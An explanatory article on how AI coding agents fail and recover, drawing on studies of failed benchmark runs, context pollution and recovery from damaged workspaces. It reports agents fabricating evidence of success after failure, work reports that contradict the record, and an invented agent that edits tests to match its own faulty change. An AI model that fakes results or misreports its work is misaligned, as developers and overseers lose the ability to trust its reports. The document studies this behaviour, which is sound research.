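# Error recovery in AI coding agents, and what it implies for agents with more at stake

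## How a coding agent works and what counts as recovery

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, running commands and editing code in a loop. A person sets the task, and the agent may then take dozens or hundreds of steps with nobody watching. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. These agents make mistakes, and error recovery is about whether the agent can still get to a completed task afterward and who repairs any damage. This matters most when an agent has access to systems that other people depend on, such as a company's production database.

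In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to make an online shop print each customer's discount on the receipt. The shop's code has a function that takes a price and returns the price after discount. At its third step, the agent searches for other code that uses this function, but it runs the search inside a documentation folder and finds nothing. It concludes that nothing else uses the function, so it rewrites the function to return only the discount, changes the function's tests to match, and runs them. The tests pass, and the agent spends a dozen more steps on the layout of the receipt. The checkout code, which is in a folder the search didn't cover, still charges the amount the function returns, so a customer who buys a $100 coat at 10% off now pays $10 instead of $90.

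Such a mistake is hard to spot because every edit after step three follows sensibly from the one before it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real run. A command to change folders failed without printing anything, and the agent went on to build a whole website in the wrong folder.

### The loop

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far developers on GitHub have adopted coding agents, defines one as a language model running in a loop, with access to tools, towards a given goal. Two parts make this work. The language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns more text; as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) puts it, the model "never acts on its own". The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It runs the model's commands, returns the results and sets the limits. (Some papers say "scaffold".)

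A run is one attempt at one task. It begins when the harness creates a history that contains only the task. The harness sends this history to the model with a list of available tools, which might let it read a file, search the code, run a command or make an edit. The model replies with some reasoning and, usually, a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, appends the output to the history, and sends the history back. Each of these turns is a step. When a reply contains no tool request, the harness treats it as the final answer and stops.

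A coding agent can run on a short loop in which the model picks each action. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a teaching agent, Ark, whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code. Valente found that Codex has the same control structure, though it is far larger. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found this loop to be the most common pattern.

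Nothing in the basic loop compares the model's reading of a result with the result itself. Ark's harness does check the form of the model's output. It rejects a reply that lacks the required fields, gives the model one chance to fix it, and corrects wrong line counts in the model's proposed changes. One of the eleven harnesses in *Harness Engineering* also has a "stuck detector", which watches for five patterns, such as an agent that repeats the same action and gets the same result. The agent in the shop would not trigger either safeguard, because its commands were all well formed and it never repeated itself.

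### The context

A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so at each step the harness has to resend everything the model needs. This text is the model's context, and it includes the record of the agent's earlier steps. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's harness, appends each new output to the previous prompt and sends the whole text, so every prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the total sent over a run grows with the square of the number of steps. Reusing the computation for the repeated part keeps the model's total computation closer to linear.

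With this design, an early mistake can keep affecting the agent's later steps. In the shop example, the agent's remark that nothing else uses the function goes into the history at step three. The model rereads it at every later step alongside real file contents and test results, with no label marking it as a guess.

A fact can affect an agent's next step only after the harness puts it into the context. This is true even of products that keep notes between sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code starts each session by loading a file of standing instructions and up to 200 lines of notes saved in earlier sessions. The harness places the text of these files in the context. An agent can also reread its workspace, the files and processes that it is changing, and what it finds there enters the context too.

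The context also has a maximum size, the context window, measured in tokens (short words or fragments of longer ones). Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that performance degrades as the window fills, even before it reaches the limit. Harnesses manage the limit in different ways. One minimal harness in *Harness Engineering* lets the history grow and relies on the window being large. Ark sends only the four most recent steps in full, plus a short list of the files it has read, the searches it has made and whether it has run the tests. Codex and Claude Code use compaction, replacing the history with a shorter version past some threshold. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code, but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

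These savings make recovery harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details about why a fix failed, and an agent without those details may well try the same fix again. To address this, Codex now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. The problem is clearer in Ark. Under its four-step rule, the output of a search at step three is gone by step eight, but the list still records that the search happened. Ark's standing instructions also tell the model not to repeat a search unless it still lacks information. This instruction saves money, but it discourages repeating the search, which is the one action that would have exposed the mistake in the shop.

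### Feedback and undo

Mistakes in software are often easy to recover from because feedback is quick and changes are easy to undo. The feedback comes mostly from tests, small programs that run the code and check what it does. An agent fixing a bug can run the tests, read the error, edit the code and run the tests again, as often as needed. Version control, usually a program named Git, stores successive snapshots of a project so that anyone can return to an earlier one. Harnesses add their own protections. Claude Code copies a file's contents before editing it, and Ark works on a temporary copy of the project and asks the user before applying any change.

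Tests can reveal errors only in what they cover, however. Valente tried Ark on ten small maintenance tasks, and it completed eight. In the other two, every test the agent could see had passed. One patch raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record had no identifier. The other renamed a function but left a module calling it by the old name, which only the hidden tests caught. Ten tasks, each attempted once by a small model, are not enough to establish a success rate, but the two failures show that an agent can fail without any sign that there is something to recover from.

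### Error, failure and recovery

Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome of a run. The distinction is worth keeping because a run can contain several errors and still succeed. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, caused the run to fail, and lock-in is the step after which no successful correction appeared. Recovery means returning, after an error, to a course that completes the task. It can involve repairs in three places, and a repair in one doesn't fix the others.

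The agent's reasoning has recovered when the false statement is removed from the context, or when a correction is added and the model acts on it. In the shop example, the agent would have to search again from the top folder, find the checkout code, and drop the claim that nothing else uses the function.

Recovering the workspace means returning files and running processes to a sound state. An agent that fully understands its mistake may still have to restore a function it rewrote. It must also restore any tests it changed to fit the rewritten function, which are easy to forget because they pass.

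Recovery of live systems covers anything outside the workspace that people or businesses depend on. Suppose the shop had already put the new code into service. Restoring the old function stops the undercharging, but it does not collect the missing $80 from anyone who has already bought a coat. No command can reverse those undercharges, so somebody has to decide whether to write to the customers or absorb the loss.

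An agent's reasoning and its workspace are separate, and Claude Code's rewind menu lets a user restore the conversation, the code, or both. If the user restores only the code, the false claim stays in the context and may lead the model to make the same edits again. Restoring only the conversation leaves the altered function in place, but the model no longer has any record of having altered it. Anthropic notes that the feature tracks changes made with the file-editing tools but not those made by shell commands, so users still need Git. Claude Code has no checkpoints for databases, deployments and other remote systems. Users control the agent's actions there through permission settings, which determine beforehand what it may do without asking.

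### Why runs fail

Even so, coding agents often succeed, and they are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often they complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

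In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures to estimate how short a task must be before agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimate is about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes on similar data from Google. The two readings are compatible, since an agent that finishes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour jobs saves a great deal of labour even though its operator must expect the rest to go wrong.

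The remedy for those runs depends on whether they fail because the agent makes mistakes or because it doesn't correct them. If correction is the problem, better checks, a timely interruption or a fresh start might rescue runs today. Otherwise, the person running the agent can do little except wait for a better model.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined 1,794 runs (610 successful and 1,184 failed) by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, so making an error does not by itself separate successful runs from failed ones. Visible signs of error were also about equally common in both groups, appearing in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such signs, the agent acted on at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but did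 so before lock-in in only 37% of the failed runs.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. In a failed run the count stops at lock-in, often well before the end, while in a successful run it covers the whole length. Lock-in is also defined as the point after which no correction worked, so the measure partly restates the fact that the run failed. The 71% includes any observable mistake, and a mistyped command is easier to fix than a false theory of the bug. Roughly 430 runs erred and recovered, while 1,184 failed, so only about 27% of the runs with an error ended in success. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on both counts.

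The fault may also lie outside the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, such as in the harness or how it manages the record of a run. In the shop, a search tool that printed the name of the folder it had searched might have been enough.

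## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

Someone investigating a failed run usually starts at the end, with the failing test or the error message, but the mistake behind it often happened many steps earlier. The gap can be large, as in the run described by Zhao and colleagues where the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder.

The agent, GPT-5 in a harness called Terminus 2, had to build the site inside an existing Git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked, though it was still in the folder where it had started. At step 6 it ran Git commands to set up a branch. These also printed nothing, and the agent moved on to building the site. It wrote pages from step 7 to step 22 without an error. At step 23 it tried to add them to the repository, and Git printed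 that the folder was not a repository.

### Three points in a failed run

In each failed run, Zhao and colleagues mark the decisive error, lock-in and the first visible sign. The annotators choose the decisive error after seeing the whole run, and it need not be the first mistake. The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong, and some failed runs never produce one. In the website run, the decisive error came at step 2, lock-in at step 6 and the first visible sign at step 23. The agent had four steps to recover before lock-in, and the error then stayed hidden for another 17.

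The study's sample is large but filtered. Terminal-Bench has 240 tasks, and seven models in three harnesses make 21 combinations, so a full set would be 5,040 runs. Of these, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. Zhao and colleagues then kept only the 89 tasks on which they could compare all 21 combinations, which left the 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs. About 71% of the runs came from an earlier collection, *CodeTracer* (2026), and the researchers generated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked those for each failed run against its full record before finalizing them.

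### How early the error comes

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and had locked in by about step 12. Among the runs that gave a visible sign, the median first sign came at about step 16.

Subtracting 7 from 12 suggests that an agent has about five steps in which to recover. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report a median recovery window of one step. Both figures are right, because the middle value of a set of gaps need not equal the gap between two middle values. Five invented runs reproduce all three numbers:

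| Run | Decisive error (step) | Lock-in (step) | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Run A made the earliest mistake but was the fourth of the five runs to lock in. Its long window between the mistake and lock-in moves the median lock-in later, to step 12, even though the other four runs had a window of one step or none.

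The real data are lopsided in the same way. In 39% of the failed runs, the decisive error and lock-in fall on the same step. In 44% the window is three steps or longer, and in 239 runs, a fifth of the total, it is longer than ten. Only about 17% have a window of one or two steps, so the median describes few runs. Zhao and colleagues also put the first visible sign around ten steps after the decisive error. That figure is also a difference between two medians, so it doesn't give the typical delay within a run.

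Knowing that a run can still be recovered before it locks in is only useful if someone can tell whether lock-in has happened. To test this, the researchers had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 2,659 opening segments from 300 failed and 300 successful runs and judge whether each run had already locked in. The model was not told how any of the runs ended. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs when it knew just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. Its median alarm came at lock-in, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures earlier than that.

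Giving the monitor the requirements helped most with errors that look reasonable on their own. It caught 22% of the cases in which an agent had ignored a requirement, up from 3% without them. For problems in the environment, which show up in the agent's behaviour anyway, the rate rose only from 38% to 42%.

### What the decisive errors were

Zhao and colleagues classified each decisive error by what triggered it. The largest group, which they call "epistemic", contains errors the agent could have avoided with information already available.

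| Group | Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acting on an unchecked assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Carrying on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
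| | Sound plan, faulty execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External blocker | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Their example of a false premise comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It put "sudo" in front of its command, to run it with an administrator's rights, and got an error that sudo could not be found. The error meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder and then, only if that worked, used sudo to create a user group. The only error was again about sudo, so the folder now existed. The agent still said it could not create the folder, and built a substitute elsewhere. The final check showed the right permissions on a folder inside /root, the administrator's home directory, so the agent had probably had administrator rights all along.

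Evidence against the agent's belief was available in both runs, but it was already in the agent's context only in the sudo run. In the website run, the failed command had printed nothing, so the agent would have had to run another command to learn which folder it was in. A harness can help in cases like the website run by always printing the current folder, but this wouldn't help an agent that misreads what is already in its context.

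The epistemic group was the largest in all 21 combinations, with shares from 44% to 80%, so the result does not depend on one weak model. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found something similar when they labelled 2,518 runs by hand and had AI judges sort the mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes. Only about a third of these were fresh errors, and the rest followed from something earlier in the run. Among reasoning errors, 69% were fresh. Someone who debugs a run by looking for bad commands will therefore mostly find the consequences of earlier problems.

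### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 24%, the agent detected that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In another 15%, it kept repeating an approach that had already failed. Runs with these two behaviours made up 39% of failed runs but 68% of the steps agents took after lock-in. In 28% of failed runs, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome.

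The remaining 15% mostly fabricated success, presenting fake evidence that the task was done. The figure rises to 26% when it includes runs in which this happened alongside other behaviour. Because 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in, Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate in response to failure and that fabrication does not cause it. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it, because an annotator who sees an agent begin to fake a result has good reason to mark that step as lock-in.

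False reports are also common outside benchmarks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that agents gave developers in real sessions. In 37% of them, at least one claim contradicted the record of the work or went beyond it. This standard is broader than fabrication, and the reports cover successful work too. In one session, an agent said its fix ensured that certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

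An agent's final report is more believable when it admits failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the records. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest spending checking time on reports that claim success.

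### Successful runs also contain errors

Most successful runs also contained an error, but their agents acted on visible errors far more often than agents in the failed runs did before lock-in. Successful recoveries were short, with a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed recoveries. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent still repairing well past the usual length should stop.

All of these comparisons are observational, so task difficulty could produce much of the contrast. An easy task gives an agent more chances to succeed and perhaps clearer errors to act on. In earlier work that the researchers cite, long runs failed more often, but that relationship reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção controlled for difficulty across 9,374 runs.

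Rahman and colleagues found that, on average, 30.5% of runs still succeed after a first mistake. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply a similar rate of 27%, although both studies draw on existing collections of Terminal-Bench runs, so their samples may overlap. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the rate was 72% on SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports with tests, but only 19% on Terminal-Bench. They attribute the higher rate on SWE-bench to its tests, which catch errors that the agent's own reasoning misses. Results from Terminal-Bench alone therefore probably understate how often agents recover in everyday bug fixing.

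These figures also come from 2025 models, which succeeded in 34% of the runs in Zhao and colleagues' study. In the newer runs that Rahman and colleagues used for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a single attempt succeeded 81.8% of the time. The two sets of tasks may differ, so the gap is not an exact measure of progress, but the 2025 failure rates should not be treated as current. It is unknown whether the mix of causes has also changed. The filtering probably removed some of the longest unproductive loops, because it dropped runs that timed out.

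### Whether a locked-in run is really lost

Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they observed no recovery. In the website run, the agent could in principle still have copied the finished pages into the repository at step 23, just after Git reported the problem.

The definition of lock-in has another weakness. A decisive error is one that determined the failure, so no successful correction follows it. If lock-in required only the absence of a correction, it would always fall on the decisive error itself. The annotators must therefore have used some judgement about when an agent stopped heading towards a fix. They agreed closely on the three points, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure corrects for chance. But weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and both annotators started from the same AI draft.

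Extra steps seldom help an agent that has committed to a wrong idea, so missing recoveries are probably not due to runs ending too soon. *CodeTracer* reports that increasing the limit from 40 steps to 150 or more raised the success rates of five models by about four percentage points at most, and did not raise GPT-5's at all.

Agents do much better with outside help. For *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) had annotators mark the decisive step in failed runs. In 30 randomly chosen runs, they replaced that step with a corrected one and let the agent resume from there. All 30 runs succeeded. The conditions were favourable, because the corrected step gave the agent the right diagnosis or edit, and the collection held only runs that had failed exactly one test. Even so, the result shows that an agent that fails to recover alone may be one correction away from success.

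Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) use a stricter standard in *SecondChance*, which covers tool-using agents outside coding. They call an error fixable only after carrying out a fix, and impossible to fix only after proving from the environment's code that no fix exists.

### Some failures have no single decisive step

All the labels so far come from people or models reading a record and judging it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead took a failed run, rebuilt the workspace and context as they stood after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at step t is the drop in that chance, V(t − 1) − V(t). Since a failed run ends with a chance of zero, its losses add up to the chance it had at the start.

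Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and in one failed run a careless search cuts its chance of success from 45% to 5%. That search accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points lost, or 80% of the failure. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the decisive step. They define the point of no return as the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point they measured.

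The experiment used 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified. It included only tasks that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts, because a run on a task it always fails has no chance of success to lose. The experiment took 15,576 continuations, about 331 for each run. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. This timing is close to that in Zhao and colleagues' study, step 7 of 27 (26%), even though the tasks and the method were different.

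In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit. The step was usually an ordinary one, such as reading a file. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Of the 32 continuations started before that search, 9 succeeded, and none of the 32 started after it did.

However, only 17 of the 47 runs lost at least half their chance of success in a single step. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps. The split was similar for a smaller model, where 40 of 60 failures were gradual. Rahman and colleagues used hand labels and found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues labeled a decisive error in every failed run, so some of their labels probably mark only one of several mistakes.

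People and AI judges who look for the first mistake in a run's record often pick a step that did no damage. Four AI judges marked what they took to be the first mistake in these runs. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the marked steps, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. The same was true of 5 of the 10 tested steps marked by a human annotator. This does not refute the labels in Zhao and colleagues' study, because their annotators knew the outcome, while Shen and colleagues' annotator did not know which runs had failed. Shen and colleagues' experiment was also limited to two models from one family in one harness. In simulated repeats, even the full procedure picked the same step only 28% of the time, so a stretch of several steps is a more realistic target than a single one.

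### Annotating a failed run

Together, these studies offer a method that one person can apply using the record of a run, the task description and the check that failed. One example is the shop run, in which the agent changed a price function and the checkout began charging $10 for a $90 coat.

The annotator first writes down what is wrong in the final result and then works backwards, as the annotators for *CodeTracer* did. They ask which earlier decision led to each problem, and stop when they reach a decision with no error before it. The checkout charges whatever the function returns, which is now the discount because the agent rewrote the function. The agent rewrote it because it believed that nothing else used the function, and that belief came from the search at step 3, which covered only the documentation folder. Nothing before step 3 was wrong, so the annotator stops there.

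Tracing backwards can go too far. Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step whose replacement would have turned the failure into a success. Taken literally, this would make step 1 the decisive error in almost any run, because a good enough first step could warn the agent against every later mistake. Their guideline avoids this problem by marking a step only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still weighing several. Rahman and colleagues add that a step is an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The search at step 3 meets both conditions, because the agent named the folder in its own command and immediately treated the empty result as settled.

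A second reading, from start to finish, guards against blaming a mistake that the agent later repaired. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every failure in a run and only then pick the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. In one run, earlier researchers had blamed a step that the system got past by switching to a different tool. Using their own definition, Barke and colleagues put the critical failure later, at a made-up file path. The annotators took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, and a typical run in the two longest sets had about 35 steps.

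The annotator can then add the trigger, lock-in and the first visible sign. In the shop, the trigger is a false premise. No sign is visible within the run because every test the agent ran passed, so the first evidence is a customer's bill. Lock-in is the hardest to place. It could be step 3, or when the agent rewrote the tests to match its mistake, after which none of them could expose it. A short note explaining the choice is more useful than a step number stated with confidence.

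An AI model can suggest which step went wrong, but a person should check its suggestions. Wang and colleagues' diagnosis tool found the annotated step in 52% of runs and came within three steps of it in 66%. General-purpose models did worse in Rahman and colleagues' tests, where the best of six found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

If the harness saved enough to rebuild the run, the annotator can test the label. They restore the context and workspace to just before step 3, let the agent continue several times, and then do the same from just after it. Shen and colleagues could rebuild only about three quarters of the runs they tried, because some commands print different output each time. Eight continuations from each point are enough to show a large drop, say from six successes to one, but a drop from five to three could easily be chance. The annotator also needs a way to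 check whether each continuation succeeded. The shop's existing tests pass in the failed run, so the annotator must first write one that buys a $100 coat at 10% off and checks that the charge is $90.

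## Working out why the agent stayed on the wrong path

Finding the step where a run went wrong doesn't explain why the agent never corrected the mistake. In the shop run, the agent decided at step 3 that nothing else used the price function, and kept believing this for more than a dozen steps. Four explanations fit. Its false statement stayed in the context, and the agent may have kept treating it as fact. The files it had rewritten, including the tests, were consistent with the mistake. The agent may have been slow to drop a plan it had put work into, as people often are. Or it may be unable to find its own errors until something outside it, such as a failing test, shows that one exists.

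These explanations need different fixes, and several can be true of the same run. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one factor and keep the others the same.

### The agent rereads its own mistakes

A language model produces text that fits what is already in its context. If the context says that nothing else uses a function, the model tends to choose steps that make sense if that is true. Usually this helps, because an agent that rechecked every finding at every step would never finish. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) uses the term "context pollution" for the harmful case and writes it as an inequality. Averaged over many tasks:

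P(correct | user's messages + model's own replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)

The record can also mislead when everything in it was true when it was recorded. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes an agent that read a shop's settings and saw that orders of 100 or more shipped free. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent did not see the change. The old reading was still in its context, so the agent said that an order of 60 did not qualify.

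Much of the evidence on context pollution comes from ordinary conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One was a word problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asked how long it would be before he was ready for the snowball fight, then gave the other facts, at most one per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, models scored 39% lower than when they got the whole instruction in one message.

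Splitting up the instructions did little damage in itself, since models given all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their full score. Two further conditions, which the researchers tried with two models on four of the tasks, help isolate the cause.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
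| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In both the second and last conditions, the user's final message contained everything the model needed, but GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower in the last. The difference must come from the earlier conversation, which was still in the context and included the model's own premature answers.

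The conversations also support this explanation. On the code and maths tasks, models that first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. Later attempts were also longer, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those the models wrote from a single message. Laban and colleagues infer that models fill gaps with guesses and then fail to remove them when the real facts arrive. The timing result is only a correlation, but the growing length is what one would expect if models were patching old attempts.

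*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that performance drops but disputes the explanation. It argues that an early guess is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and that the trouble comes from the user, who gives the request in pieces and never objects to a wrong guess, so the model takes the next piece as agreement. On the paper's version of the test, GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in the first study, fell from 92.7 to 48.5. Placing a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete request raised GPT-5.2 to 72.6, and the other two models tested gained about 20 points each. With GPT-4o-mini, summarising the conversation or adding a memory system gained only one to three points.

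Liu and colleagues also argue that the missing information "is simply absent" from the conversation, so a larger model could not recover it. That may be true halfway through, but by the end the user has supplied every piece, and the same pieces are enough when given in one message. Their remedy doesn't settle the dispute either, because we would expect an improvement under either explanation. The assistant answers a rewritten request instead of working from its own earlier replies, and the rewriting model was told to ignore the assistant's responses when collecting facts.

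Removing only the model's replies is a cleaner test. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using the maths conversations from Laban and colleagues' test, and accuracy partly recovered. In the conversations that improved, they found that the model had originally invented a detail, or made a flawed argument that the problem was impossible, and carried the error through several turns.

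They also looked at real conversations and estimated that earlier replies had contaminated about 14% of GPT-5.2's responses. In one example, a user asked for code using UMAP, a data-plotting method, and later asked to switch to another, t-SNE. The model carried a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote the code correctly.

To test whether long contexts caused the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 flagged errors they retested disappeared. This shows that length alone does not produce these particular errors. It is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because removing the replies left no earlier code or invented fact to carry over.

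Dropping a model's own turns does not always help. In real conversations it modestly lowered response quality, because some requests refer to what the model said before. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping everything, and sometimes better. Deletion is riskier for a coding agent, because its record also contains the files it has read and the errors it has seen.

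In these conversations the model never ran a tool and read the result, so the 39% does not estimate how much coding agents lose. A coding agent usually gets its whole task at the start but gathers evidence one file or error message at a time. It can settle on a theory before it has read the file that would refute it, much as the chat models answered before they had all the facts. Shen and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since the largest drop in an agent's chance of success usually came at or before its first edit. The important difference is that tool output can contradict a coding agent, whereas the simulated users never contradicted the chat models.

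### The agent works in damaged files

Even with a clean context, an agent may be working with the results of the earlier mistake. Suppose a new agent takes over the shop project and knows nothing about the first run. It reads a function that returns the discount and finds tests that check for the discount. Because the code matches the tests, the agent has no reason to suspect either unless it looks at the project's Git history.

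Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, tried to measure this effect in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). It had a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempt the tasks in Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed. It then had five stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) try to finish the tasks from where those runs had ended. Models averaged 26.3% from a clean start and 11.2% from the failed runs, a relative fall of 57%.

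Letta then varied what the new agent received:

- Only the damaged workspace. Performance was already well below that from a clean start.
- The workspace and a summary of the failed agent's actions. Performance was worse.
- The workspace and the full list of actions. Performance was worst of all.

The first result shows that damaged files hurt an agent even when it has read nothing from the failed run. The other two support the explanation that the record of the run also does harm, which is surprising because a summary of earlier attempts sounds useful. The ordering doesn't show how much of the 57% comes from the files and how much from the record, and the answer probably varies by task. For example, an agent can easily ignore a wrong note in a text file, but it has to deal with a half-installed database.

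Part of the fall may come from Letta leaving out the tasks that GPT-4o-mini had solved, which were probably the easiest. If the 26.3% covers the full set, leaving them out could explain the whole fall only if GPT-4o-mini had solved about 17% of the tasks and all five stronger models had solved those same tasks. That is unlikely, given that GPT-5 solved only 20.2% overall, so most of the fall is probably real.

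A larger limitation is that another model made the mistakes. An agent that takes over from GPT-4o-mini may be better at doubting the work than an agent that did the work itself, or worse at understanding it. The experiment is therefore closer to handing a failed job to a new agent than to self-correction.

Letta also found that Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model from a clean start at 34.8%, came third when starting from the failed runs, where GPT-5 came first. *Recovery-Bench*, the version for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, concludes that recovery is a distinct ability. With an average of 11.2%, however, each model finished only a few tasks, so a few lucky runs could change the order.

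These results also describe models from 2025. By February 2026, Letta's leaderboard had scores for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on *Context-Bench* (2025), which tests how well agents find and use information in files, but not on Recovery-Bench. Terminal-Bench scores have since risen a great deal, but it is unclear whether the gap between clean and damaged starts has closed.

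### Escalation of commitment

People often keep investing in a failing project, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. When they do so because of what they have already invested, this is the sunk-cost effect. Aviation investigators describe a related pattern, plan continuation error, in which a crew keeps to its original plan, such as a landing, after conditions no longer suit it. An agent that spends 20 steps trying to fix the wrong problem looks much the same from outside.

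Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the human habit of sticking with a failing choice. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini with a classic business experiment. A manager invests $10 million in one of two company divisions, learns how that division has done, and then divides another $20 million between the two. In the original study, people were most likely to keep backing a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

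The model did the opposite, giving a failing division slightly less when it had chosen that division itself ($4.65 million of the $20 million) than when a predecessor had chosen it ($5.18 million). A division that had done well received about $14 million either way. As an adviser, o4-mini supported none of 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division.

The results changed when Barkett and colleagues added social pressure. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they kept funding the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. However, the published figures for this experiment conflict. The average share going to one of the divisions is 46% in one group and 99% in the other, but 49% across both, which cannot be right when the groups are the same size.

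In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a struggling division for two decades. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay and held stock options tied to that division. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. This is weak evidence of escalation, because the character had a financial reason to favour the division. The researchers also compared the result with an even split, rather than with the model's choice when the personal story was left out.

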